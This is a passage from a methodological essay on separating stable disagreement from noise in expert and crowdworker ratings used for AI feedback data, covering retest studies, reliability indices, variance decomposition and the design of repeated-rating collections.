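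Slovic's study of two stockbrokers allows a rougher but more useful calculation. Each broker rated 128 invented companies on a nine-point scale, from strong advice against buying to strong advice to buy. Factors and combinations of factors with significant effects explained about 79% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 85% in the other's, after correcting for chance fit. This leaves at most about 21% and 15% for noise. If the brokers had shared a policy, their ratings should have correlated at around 0.8. The actual correlation was 0.32, although the first broker had recruited the second as someone with a similar approach.

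Most of that disagreement must have been stable, at least over the three weeks the brokers spent on the companies. They differed over what counts as good evidence, since one relied more on price and volume charts and the other on earnings and profit margins. This was hardly a difference in values, because both were trying to predict which stocks would rise. The noise estimate calls for some caution because the brokers took the cases home in a notebook and could have looked back at earlier ratings.

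### What raises and lowers self-agreement

The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of rater, because almost any rater will look consistent on a retest padded with obviously terrible answers. In the unsteady version of the headache example, Abara's scores from the two weeks correlate at 0.31, but only because the set includes answer 6, the one with the dangerous dose, which she scored 1 both times. Without it, the correlation is −0.40.

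Borderline cases have the opposite effect, as a large retest of laypeople shows. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, including years of life gained, dependent children and drinking before the diagnosis. They made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session.

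In two of those six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, four features favoured each patient, and in the last two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. Answers were significantly less stable in the four evenly balanced cases. They were also less stable when the weights fitted to a participant's other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Two good chatbot answers with different strengths resemble the balanced cases, and developers improving an already capable model will collect many such comparisons.

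A retest can also fail because the case is presented differently the second time. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* describes an experiment in which radiologists read difficult films with made-up clinical histories that pointed either to bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, or to a normal chest. The histories changed both the diagnoses and the features the radiologists reported seeing. A retest should therefore keep the prompt, the instructions and ideally the surrounding items constant. The same effect can distort policy capturing. If the doctor who scores an answer also records whether it "lists adequate warning signs", her overall opinion may influence what she records. Someone else should code the cues, because otherwise a cue can seem to explain her score when her opinion of the answer partly determined how she coded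 it.

Vague scales also add noise. A doctor who isn't sure what separates a 3 from a 4 can move the boundary from one session to the next without noticing. If she scores every answer one point higher the second time, her retest correlation will still be perfect, even though none of her scores match. Krippendorff's alpha would be below 1. Clearly labeling the information raters use also seems to help. In a doctoral dissertation, Ogilvie found that people used cues more consistently when the cues had labels, and that experts used them more consistently than novices.

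An expert's preference can depend on how the question is asked, and repeating the question in the same form won't reveal this. *Moral preference reversals* (*Cognition*, 2024) found across five studies that people's moral judgments can fully reverse between tasks, including rating. A doctor might score one answer higher when she sees each alone but pick the other in a direct comparison, and do both again next month. Repeating either task would show high self-agreement, so a developer would have to use both to detect the reversal.

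Memory inflates self-agreement, since a rater who remembers giving an answer a 4 may give it another 4 to be consistent. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent this by shuffling the order of the features and swapping which patient appeared on the left. Chatbot answers are harder to disguise because a rater may recognise an odd phrase or a striking example, and rewording the answer would create a new item. The obvious remedies are to wait longer before repeating an answer and to show many new answers in between, but a longer gap also gives the rater more time to change her mind for good reasons.

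Asking experts the same question twice can lead them to reconsider their answers. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tested whether people become more consistent about pairs of morally equivalent cases when they can respond again. Some participants saw the cases separately again, some saw the two side by side, and some also got a prompt to assess their own consistency. The result, as given in the subtitle, was that "Repeated evaluation reduces moral inconsistency". A person who corrects herself will agree with her earlier answers less than one who repeats a mistake. A developer who wants to measure noise should therefore leave such prompts out of the retest, but one who wants the expert's best judgment may want to include them.

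### Consistency as a test of expertise

Einhorn thought that reliability was part of what makes someone an expert, because noise limits how closely a judge's ratings can correlate with the truth. On average, that correlation can't exceed the square root of her retest correlation, and neither can the fit of a regression to her ratings. A retest correlation of 0.63 gives a ceiling of 0.79. Einhorn also expected experts to agree with each other on how to sort, measure and weigh the evidence. That requirement suits biopsies better than headache advice. Under it, Abara and Brandt could not both be experts, even if they differed only in their values.

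Reliability alone is too easy to achieve, because a doctor who gives every answer a 3 is perfectly reliable. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore combined it with discrimination, the ability to treat different cases differently. Their measure, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, also takes its name from the statistician William Cochran, who had proposed a similar ratio:

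CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

If a rater scores each item *k* times, discrimination is *k* times the variance of her average scores for the items. Inconsistency is the variance among her repeated scores for the same item, averaged over the items. The CWS index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, and a rater who scored at random would get about 1. In the unsteady version of the example, Abara's discrimination is 3.15 and her inconsistency is 1.42, so her index is 2.2, the same as Brandt's. In the steady version, neither doctor has any inconsistency, so the index is infinite for both. Like the correlation, the index depends heavily on the items. Without answer 6, Abara's index in the unsteady version falls to 0.5. Comparing two raters by their CWS is therefore fair only if they rated the same answers.

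A judge can be consistently wrong. If Brandt consistently relied on an outdated guideline about dangerous headaches, she would still get an infinite score. So would a doctor who graded answers by their length. Einhorn found an example in 1972 among pathologists who rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the individual features they recorded did predict survival when he combined them statistically.

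Weiss and other colleagues later tested the index on two tasks with right answers. They ranked people by CWS and by average error, and the two rankings correlated at 0.46 for mental arithmetic and 0.68 for golf putting. This is decent support for an index computed without the right answers, but the correlations are low enough that some people could be consistent but wrong. How well a fitted model matched a person's answers was related to neither accuracy nor CWS, which is another reason to treat model fit and self-agreement as separate measures.

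Closeness to the group's consensus was a good predictor of accuracy on both tasks. This is expected for arithmetic, because people who solve a problem correctly all give the same answer, while wrong answers vary. A developer who ranked doctors by their closeness to consensus would give lower ranks to those who hold the minority view on appointments.

For this reason, a low score is better grounds for doubting a doctor's ratings than a high score is for trusting them. A developer can give less weight to a doctor who scores near 1 on a reasonable mix of answers, because her ratings provide little information about medicine or her values. If she scores high, the developer has reason to look more closely at what she is consistent about. To find out whether she is repeating an error, the developer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a patient outcome, a current guideline or her own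 explanation.

### How stable are moral choices?

Most of these retests concern facts, such as how severe a disease is or how long a task will take. When Abara weighs a missed haemorrhage against wasted appointments, there may be no fact for her to get wrong, and her values should arguably be steadier than her estimates. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren (2022) writes that the stability of moral judgments is one source of evidence about the role moral values play in them, and that laypeople seem to expect these judgments to be stable.

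Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation by asking the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. They had fewer than 50 participants. In a larger study with a similar design, Keswani and colleagues found that participants departed from their own usual choice in 6–20% of repeated presentations, on average. At the upper end of that range, if someone chooses patient A 80% of the time and patient B 20% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will conflict about one time in three.

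These figures probably underestimate inconsistency in the general public, because the analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and finished at least three sessions. Professionals might be more or less consistent, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' real decisions may differ from laypeople's hypothetical ones.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's choices are not just "random noise", since they were more common in difficult cases, among people who used more features, and when people took longer to decide. But noise should also cause more changes in difficult cases. If a person's opinion of each patient varies a little from day to day, her choice will change only when she rates the patients nearly equally. Longer deliberation may also be a sign that the choice was close.

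The study has better evidence that some people really changed how they decided. It fitted a model to each participant's 60 choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement between the models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Among participants whose answers and models were both relatively unstable, a model trained on one session also tended to predict later sessions less well the further away they were. This trend was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. If the instability were only constant random noise, the predictions would have been equally bad for every later session.

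A third result is weaker evidence. The same participants showed a large total shift in how heavily they weighted the features, but the measure sums the squared changes between successive sessions, so it grows with every change, even one that returns a participant's weights to their earlier values.

Another 55 participants changed their answers relatively often while their fitted models stayed fairly similar, much like the students who rated the plants. A developer can average out the noise in ratings from someone whose weights are steady, but averaging the ratings of someone who has changed their mind gives a compromise between their old view and their new one. She can't tell these people apart with only two ratings per item. With six ratings, a change of mind would tend to look like A, A, A, B, B, B, while noise would look more like A, B, A, A, B, A.

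Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, and this trend has two possible explanations. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide to their views. Or they may have worked out what they believed, in which case their later choices are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

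Asking experts about their principles instead of particular answers may do little to avoid the instability. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared judgments about dilemmas in which someone must be sacrificed to save others with responses to two questionnaires on general moral concerns. All of them were about equally stable over time on three measures.

Some apparent instability comes from a consistent rule. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The number of lives saved rose or fell across the repetitions. Most people kept to one answer, while 24.6% either switched at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their switching point depended on whether the number was rising or falling. Someone who always switches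 at ten lives is following a rule, and would give the same answers if she saw the same numbers again. Hysteresis is an order effect, which a developer can reduce by randomising the order of the items.

An expert with firm values can still score the same answer differently on different occasions. Suppose a doctor has cared deeply throughout her career about catching every haemorrhage, and equally about sparing patients needless fear. She will waver on answers where the two concerns balance. Her changing scores on those answers are noise, but her stable commitments should show up in the weight she gives each concern across a few hundred other answers.

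## Splitting disagreement into stable differences and noise

If a panel of doctors rates some answers twice, a developer can estimate how much of the panel's disagreement is stable by treating each rating as a sum of parts and working out how much each part varies.

### The parts of a rating

The usual model has five parts:

rating = overall mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion error

The item part is how far an answer's average score, across all raters, lies above or below the overall mean. The rater part is a rater's tendency to score high or low overall, such as a doctor's habit of scoring everything half a point low. The rater-by-item part is a rater's lasting opinion of one answer, beyond what the answer's general quality and her general severity would predict. Occasion error is the part of her score that changes when she rates the same answer again.

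Abara gave answer 1 a 5 in week one. The overall mean is about 3.2 and the two doctors' scores for that answer average 4, so the item part is about +0.8. Neither doctor scores noticeably higher than the other overall, so the rater part is about zero. That leaves one point, which belongs to the rater-by-item part in the steady version, where Abara gives the answer another 5 the second time, and to occasion error in the unsteady version, where she gives it a 3.

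The rater-by-item part includes the differences in cue weights that policy capturing measures, such as the extra credit Abara gives for recommending an appointment. In a Brunswik Society (2000) newsletter, James Hogge described how he and Steve Schilling divided disagreement into differences in cue use and error by fitting one statistical model to all the judges at once, letting each judge have her own weights.

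### Why *Noise* counts stable differences as noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use their own names for the three sources of disagreement among raters. The table matches these names to the terms in the model and gives the variances for an example.

| Part | Name in *Noise* | Recurs when the rater repeats the item? | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | none | yes | 0.30 |
| Rater | level noise | yes | 0.20 |
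| Rater-by-item | pattern noise | yes | 0.25 |
| Occasion error | occasion noise | no | 0.25 |

Two of their three kinds of noise are therefore stable differences. Sibony and Sunstein write in their summary of *Noise* that pattern noise "reflects the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals".

Their usage makes sense for the cases they care about most. The Harvard Kennedy School's page on the book defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", and a criminal sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. A defendant has no reason to care whether the harsher judge would be equally harsh next week. Insurance is similar because underwriters set prices on behalf of one company, which loses customers if a premium is too high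 and loses money on claims if it is too low.

The definition fits contested values less well. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman describes bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability. Both require a correct answer to measure errors against. Abara and Brandt disagree about what the correct answer is, and nobody has shown that their judgments ought to be identical. Arguably, a chatbot's advice shouldn't depend on which doctors the recruiter found, much as a criminal sentence shouldn't depend on the judge. That is a good reason for the developer to decide openly how the chatbot should weigh missed haemorrhages against needless appointments. It isn't a reason to treat Brandt's opinion like an accidental click, so for a developer's purposes only occasion noise counts as noise.

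### What repeated scores add

In the example, the variances add up to 1.00. With one rating from each doctor for each answer, the ICC is 0.30 and the other 0.70 is unexplained. If all the doctors rated the same answers, a developer can use their averages to separate out the level differences, which account for 0.20. The remaining 0.50 is still a mixture of lasting opinions and noise.

Now the doctors rate the answers again. Two different doctors' scores for the same answers have a covariance of 0.30, because they share only the answers' general quality. One doctor's first and second scores have a covariance of 0.55, because they also share her own opinions of particular answers. The difference, 0.25, is the rater-by-item variance. The squared gap between her two scores for an answer averages 0.50, and half of that, 0.25, is the occasion variance, since both scores contribute error to the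 gap. Of the 0.70 that was unexplained, 0.25 is therefore noise and the other 0.45 is stable.

Whether all of the 0.45 matters depends on how the developer interprets level differences. The same problem arises in research on taste. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* uses the "beholder index", which Hönekopp proposed for ratings of facial attractiveness and which measures the share of non-noise variance that comes from private taste. *Warm, lively, rough?*, on responses to artworks, explains that the index has two versions, one for researchers who think level differences reflect only scale use and one for those who think they reflect real evaluations. In the example, private opinion makes up 0.25/0.55, or 45%, without level differences and 0.45/0.75, or 60%, with them. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves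 them out as a precaution. A developer should hesitate to leave them out automatically, because a doctor who thinks chatbots should not advise on headaches at all will score every answer low for a reason unrelated to how she uses the scale.

The five-part model also simplifies what happens between sessions. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* describes a fuller model, with parts for the session and for each pairing of judge, picture and session. If Abara is strict about everything one Monday, the five-part model counts this as occasion error in each score. But her strictness lowers all her Monday scores, so averaging many of them won't remove the effect.

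### Correcting agreement between raters for noise

Developers often report the correlation between raters instead of variances. In the example, two doctors' scores correlate at 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. The denominator excludes the 0.20 for level because adding a constant to all of one doctor's scores doesn't change the correlation. One doctor's two sets of scores correlate at 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69.

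In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a way to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error:

corrected correlation = correlation between raters / √(first rater's retest correlation × second rater's retest correlation)

Here the correction gives 0.375/0.69, or about 0.55, which is how strongly the doctors' averages would correlate if each doctor could rate every answer many times without remembering it. The gap between 0.55 and 1 is stable disagreement about particular answers. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) adapts the correction to kappa-type agreement statistics, which can handle categories and missing ratings.

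The correction can considerably change how real data are interpreted. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that different people's ratings of how dominant unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.37. Each person's repeated ratings correlated at 0.62, so the corrected correlation between people is about 0.60. Ratings of gender correlated at 0.79 between people and 0.87 on repetition, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.91. People evidently share a standard for gender and have partly individual standards for dominance, but they agree about dominance much more than the uncorrected correlation would indicate.

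The correction for noise depends on an accurate retest correlation. If raters remember their earlier answers, this correlation is inflated, so the developer corrects too little and overstates the stable disagreement. Using the fit of a captured policy instead usually makes the developer correct too much and understate the stable disagreement, because the cues miss some stable opinions. With noisy raters and few repeats, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

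### Pairwise comparisons

The same reasoning works when doctors choose the better of two answers. Suppose each doctor makes the same choice on 68% of repeated pairs. Assume that she has a stable preference on every pair and follows it with probability *p*. She repeats her choice if she follows her preference both times or departs from it both times:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is *p* = 0.80, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. She follows her preference 80% of the time.

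Two doctors with identical preferences agree if both follow them or both depart from them, which also happens 68% of the time. A panel this noisy would therefore reach only 68% agreement even if its members had no real differences. Two doctors with opposite preferences agree when exactly one of them departs from her own preference, which happens 2 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 32%, of the time.

Now suppose the doctors agree on 60% of pairs. If they have opposite preferences on a share *c* of the pairs, then:

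0.68(1 − c) + 0.32c = 0.60

This gives *c* = 0.08/0.36, so about 22% of pairs are contested. A developer who sees doctors disagree on 40% of pairs might put the contested share at nearly double its true value.

One important assumption behind the result is that every pair is equally noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings express stable preferences, some express weak ones that depend on context, and some have no preference behind them. Suppose the doctors always follow firm preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They will still repeat 68% of their choices, but if they agree with each other on 60% of pairs, their preferences conflict on only 8%. If instead they waver most on the pairs where their preferences conflict, and repeat only 60% of their choices there, the same overall figures imply that those pairs make up 40% of the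 total. The developer should therefore estimate self-agreement separately for different kinds of pair, if she has enough repeated ratings.

The calculation also assumes that the doctors are equally noisy. Suppose two doctors have identical preferences, but one follows them 95% of the time and the other 65%. They agree on about 64% of pairs, and their self-agreement averages 72.5%. Using that average in the calculation would make a fifth of the pairs look contested when none are. Spearman's correction avoids this error if the developer uses each doctor's own self-agreement rate and first converts every agreement rate *a* to 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for coin tossing and 1 for perfect agreement. The corrected value equals 1 − 2*c*. In the main example it is 0.20/0.36, or 0.56, so *c* is again 22%.

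The two ratings must also be independent. If memory of the first rating had raised self-agreement from a true 62% to 68%, only 8% of pairs would be contested. A change of mind between ratings has the opposite effect, because it makes a considered preference look like noise.

Raters may also share errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. If so, hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't average out the shift. The shift would also raise agreement among raters and hide some of the contested pairs. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. A milder version seems plausible for doctors, who might all prefer shorter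 answers when they are rushing to finish a batch. Repeating the pairs on an equally rushed day would make that preference look stable.

### How many repeats are enough

The contested share is very sensitive to self-agreement, which is itself an estimate. If a developer measures self-agreement of 68% on 75 repeated pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Even if the 60% agreement between doctors is exact, that margin leaves the contested share very uncertain. At the low end, self-agreement is 57%, which is below the agreement between doctors, and there is no sign of contested pairs. At the high end, it is 79%, and about a third of pairs are contested.

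About 930 independent repeats would reduce the margin to 3 points and put the contested share between 17% and 26%. One doctor can't reasonably supply that many, but a panel can by pooling its members' repeats. The pooled estimate is usable for the panel as a whole, but the estimate for each doctor remains rough.

Margins of error for variance components also need care. *Private and Shared Taste* gives no standard errors for them because the estimates usually don't follow a normal distribution. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands chatbots recommend, uses the bootstrap instead. It redraws the data at random 2,000 times, recalculates the result each time and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. A developer should redraw doctors and items together with all their ratings, because ratings by the same doctor or of the same item are not independent.

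### Dividing a budget among items, raters and repeats

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, uses these variances to plan data collection. A first study estimates them, and a "decision study" then projects how dependable the results would be with more raters, items or repeats. *The Dice Roll Method* points out that a single ICC cannot show which of these to add.

Suppose the developer wants to know how good each answer is in the opinion of the average doctor. If *n* doctors each rate an answer *m* times, the dependability of their average is:

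0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45/n + 0.25/(n × m))

Adding doctors reduces both error terms, while having each doctor rate an answer more times reduces only the noise. The table shows three ways to divide four ratings of an answer between doctors and repeats. The last column shows how reliably each doctor's average reflects her lasting opinions of the answers.

| Four ratings per answer | Dependability for the average doctor's opinion | Reliability for each doctor's own opinion |
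|---|---|---|
| Four doctors, once each | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Two doctors, twice each | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| One doctor, four times | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The best way to collect ratings depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For the average opinion, a rating from a new doctor is always worth more than a repeat rating at the same price. Repeats are better for estimating what one doctor thinks of one answer. To estimate how she weighs cues, the developer should mostly give her new answers, since noise averages out across them without repeats.

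The trade-off is different if the developer wants a chatbot's average score. With 200 answers and five doctors, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of doctors, because each doctor's level affects all her scores. Doubling the answers reduces the error variance by about 2%, while doubling the doctors nearly halves it. If the same doctors score two chatbots, though, their levels cancel out and adding answers becomes worthwhile again.

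In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had language models rate the severity of depression in 189 interviews, varying the model, the wording of the request and the answer format. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between patients explained only 10.5%. Averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised dependability from 0.11 for a single combination to 0.53, and was a much better use of the budget than asking one model repeatedly would have been.

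This way of scoring plans counts every stable difference between raters as error. If a third of doctors share Brandt's view, a larger panel gives a more precise average of two opposed opinions, but a decision study can't show whether that average is worth having.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, applied the pairwise reasoning to existing datasets. They wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions about, for example, which online comments are toxic. For each person and comment they define a primary label, which is the one she would give most often if she labelled the comment repeatedly and attentively without remembering her earlier labels. The flip rate *q* is the chance that any given label differs from the primary one. If people contradict themselves on a share *d* of repeats, then with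 two possible labels:

q = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

For the doctors who repeat 68% of their choices, *d* is 0.32 and *q* is 0.20.

Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments with 4–10 raters each and 100,696 repeated labels. Very few comments had more than two repeats, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how evenly the raters had split and estimated one flip rate for each group. Where 55–60% of raters had chosen the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 0.176. The next step is to correct the votes:

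corrected share = (observed share − q) / (1 − 2q)

If six of ten people call a comment toxic, the share after correcting for flipped votes is about 65%. The correction raises the majority's share because the larger side loses more votes to flips than it gains.

When a minority's share is below the flip rate, the formula would make it negative, so Gordon and colleagues set it to zero. This is reasonable on average, but if one doctor in ten prefers a particular answer and the flip rate for such answers is above 10%, this removes her vote even if she would repeat it every time.

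A hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label can show how much disagreement remains after correcting for noise. Measured against the raw individual labels for toxicity, its precision was 0.710, meaning that 71% of the individual labels on the comments it flagged were also "toxic". Correcting for noise raised this only to 0.774, so most of the disagreement was apparently stable. In a dataset of web pages labelled for adult content, the correction raised accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%.

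Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 2,662 cases in which the same person had labelled the same comment at least three times, so they could treat that person's most frequent label as the primary one. The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between accuracy calculated from single labels and accuracy calculated from primary labels. This supports the direction of the correction, but most of the error remained. The method is better suited to estimating disagreement across a large dataset than to deciding whether people really disagree about one item.

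### Partial tests without repeats

Many datasets have no repeated ratings, but some still contain evidence of stable differences. If Abara really gives more weight to appointments than her colleagues do, she should do so in any large batch of answers. A developer can split each doctor's answers into two random halves, calculate how the doctor deviates from her colleagues in each half, and check whether the deviations match.

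*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) used this split-half test on 72 people who each rated 30 emotional situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was. Raters agreed only modestly, with an ICC of 0.441 for the average of about 3.7 raters, or roughly 0.18 for one rater. Yet individual differences in one half of a person's situations correlated at 0.66 with those in the other half, a correlation that pure noise could not have produced.

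The test detects only tendencies that extend across items, so a doctor's firm opinion about just one answer still looks like noise. Her mood that day can also look like a lasting trait if she rated everything in one sitting. Splitting the ratings by session instead of at random helps with this.

Gordon and colleagues offer another method for datasets without repeated labels. They use singular value decomposition, a technique common in recommender systems, to predict each person's labels from patterns across all raters, and treat the prediction errors as flips. The method estimated a flip rate of 0.163 for the toxicity data, compared with 0.122 from repeated labels. Its estimate for adult content was much further off, at 0.226 compared with 0.054. Gordon and colleagues warn that the method handles views poorly when one person holds them consistently but no group shares them. A small panel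 of specialists may well include people with such views, and the developer would mistake their opinions for noise.

Raters' backgrounds can also help distinguish stable differences from noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that uses them to identify systematic disagreement, whereas older models assume that any departure from the consensus is a mistake. If emergency doctors and family doctors repeatedly divide over the same answers, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if Abara and Brandt had identical careers, their backgrounds wouldn't show whether their disagreement was systematic.

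A developer can also ask raters to review earlier work. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Some reviewers were consistently stricter than others, and particular reviewers tended to accept particular people's work. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that individual interpretation matters more in this task than shared confusion about hard items. The evidence is thin because four people form only 16 combinations of labeller and reviewer. In four of those, people reviewed their own work, and they may find their own reasoning easier to accept. Chew and colleagues note that two people can also agree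 consistently because they share a bad shortcut.

### A collection design

These results suggest a plan for a developer who can afford 6,000 comparisons from 20 doctors, or 300 each. All 20 could judge the same 60 pairs, then judge them again later. Each doctor's other 180 comparisons would be of new pairs, enough for three doctors to judge each of 1,200 pairs. Repeats would then make up 20% of the comparisons, the same share as in a study in the Brunswik Society newsletter, where 15 of the 75 profiles that students judged were repeats.

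The shared core matters because self-agreement and agreement between doctors are comparable only on the same items. If the developer repeated only easy pairs, self-agreement would be high and she would overestimate the contested share. The core should therefore be a random sample of the pairs used in training. It would provide 1,200 repeats, but because these cover only 60 different pairs, the margin of error for the panel's self-agreement would be about 3 points at best. A single doctor's 60 repeats would give a margin of about 12 points.

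No study here establishes the right gap between ratings. Two weeks, with a hundred or more other comparisons in between, seems a sensible minimum. The developer could repeat half of the core after two weeks and half after two months. If self-agreement is clearly lower after two months, either doctors still remembered some of their first ratings at two weeks or some doctors have changed their minds.

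The developer should shuffle the order of the pairs for each doctor and each session, and swap the left and right answers in the repeats. For a doctor who always picks the left answer, the swap lowers self-agreement from 100% to zero. The doctors shouldn't know which pairs are repeats. The developer also needs to record each choice with the doctor's identity, the session, the time taken and the order of presentation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets available for analysis don't reliably include rater identities, which all of these calculations require.

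Repeats also help with quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that checking raters against their own earlier answers detects careless raters better than checking them against an expert. This holds over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. On such pairs, a careful rater will often disagree with a careful expert. But paying doctors for consistency would encourage them to keep notes of their choices, which would ruin the measurement.

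Finally, the developer can reword the answers in 15 of the 60 core pairs before repeating them, keeping the medical content the same. Remembering their earlier choices raises doctors' self-agreement on exact copies, while a preference for the new wording lowers it on reworded pairs, so the true rate probably lies between the two. If the doctors repeat 72% of their choices on exact copies and 66% on reworded pairs, and agree with each other on 60%, then 19% to 27% of pairs are contested, before allowing for sampling error.

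## What repeated ratings show in AI feedback data

Few AI projects build repeats into their data collection. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers report self-agreement. Many of the other papers had no need for human ratings, so the share among papers that use them is higher than 0.07%. More than half of the 56 deal with machine translation.

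The 56 papers provide little evidence about how long to wait before having someone rate an item again. Fifteen don't give enough detail to work out the gap between ratings, and most of the rest repeated items within one session, which tends to understate noise. Two compared gaps. In one, people matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and their self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew from a week to a month. In the other, people rated items on a scale and contradicted themselves more after a few days than after a few minutes. Fading memory and changing moods could both produce this pattern.

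### A two-week retest of crowdworkers

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest. They took 50 texts from each of four published datasets, choosing texts on which the original labellers had often disagreed. Crowdworkers in the United States labelled all 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished.

| Task | Possible labels | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with herself |
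|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to something? | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% |

On average, people contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the texts. A few careless workers can't explain this, because even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of her labels and the least consistent repeated 67.5%. Tasks that sound objective didn't reliably get more consistent answers, since people changed their answers about whether one sentence follows from another slightly more often than about whether a text is offensive.

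For the two tasks with two labels, the calculation for pairwise comparisons roughly estimates how much disagreement was stable. If everyone was equally noisy, two raters held opposite opinions on about one in eight of the texts checked for offensiveness, although they gave different labels to nearly one in three. For the last task in the table, they held opposite opinions on an estimated 7% of texts and gave different labels to 24%. Most of this disagreement was therefore noise, even though people were known to disagree about these texts.

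Gordon and colleagues found nearly the opposite for toxic comments, where most of the disagreement remained after the correction. Both results can be right, because Gordon and colleagues covered a whole dataset, and on its most evenly divided comments people contradicted themselves about as often as they did on Abercrombie and colleagues' contested texts. The estimate of one in eight is also quite imprecise because it comes from 16 raters.

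Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to explain why raters disagree. In their scheme, raters who disagree with each other but are consistent with themselves probably have different perspectives. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters' work is poor. To test this, two researchers read the texts and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They hardly agreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Even after they resolved their disagreements, their marks had no significant relation to either kind of agreement.

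Abercrombie and colleagues accept that they failed to validate the scheme, but with a kappa of 0.02, the marks were too unreliable to validate anything. The result is a better argument against reading contested items and guessing why raters split than against the scheme itself. Zhang and colleagues used that method to explain disagreement over chatbot answers. The scheme also does not correct for noise, so raters may still have a stable difference on an item that scores badly on both kinds of agreement.

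A small study of chatbot answers comes closer to the pattern that the scheme assigns to different perspectives. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning and in form, each on a five-point scale. Each person rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They repeated 18 of 24 scores exactly for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, where no score changed by more than a point. Self-agreement was about the same for both, but Krippendorff's alpha between raters was 0.61 for form and only 0.33 for meaning. The raters seem to share a standard for similar form but to differ, fairly consistently, over what counts as the same meaning. Three repeats per person is thin evidence, and the raters probably differ more in how they read the question than in what they value.

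### Ratings with no preference behind them

A person who contradicts herself may have had no opinion in the first place. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), also titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, makes this case. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's ratings.) The paper starts from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked people the same policy questions at different times. On many issues, many respondents' earlier and later answers had a correlation close to zero. Converse concluded that these respondents had no opinion and called their answers non-attitudes. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

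Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories:

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the task required an answer | The score changes when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
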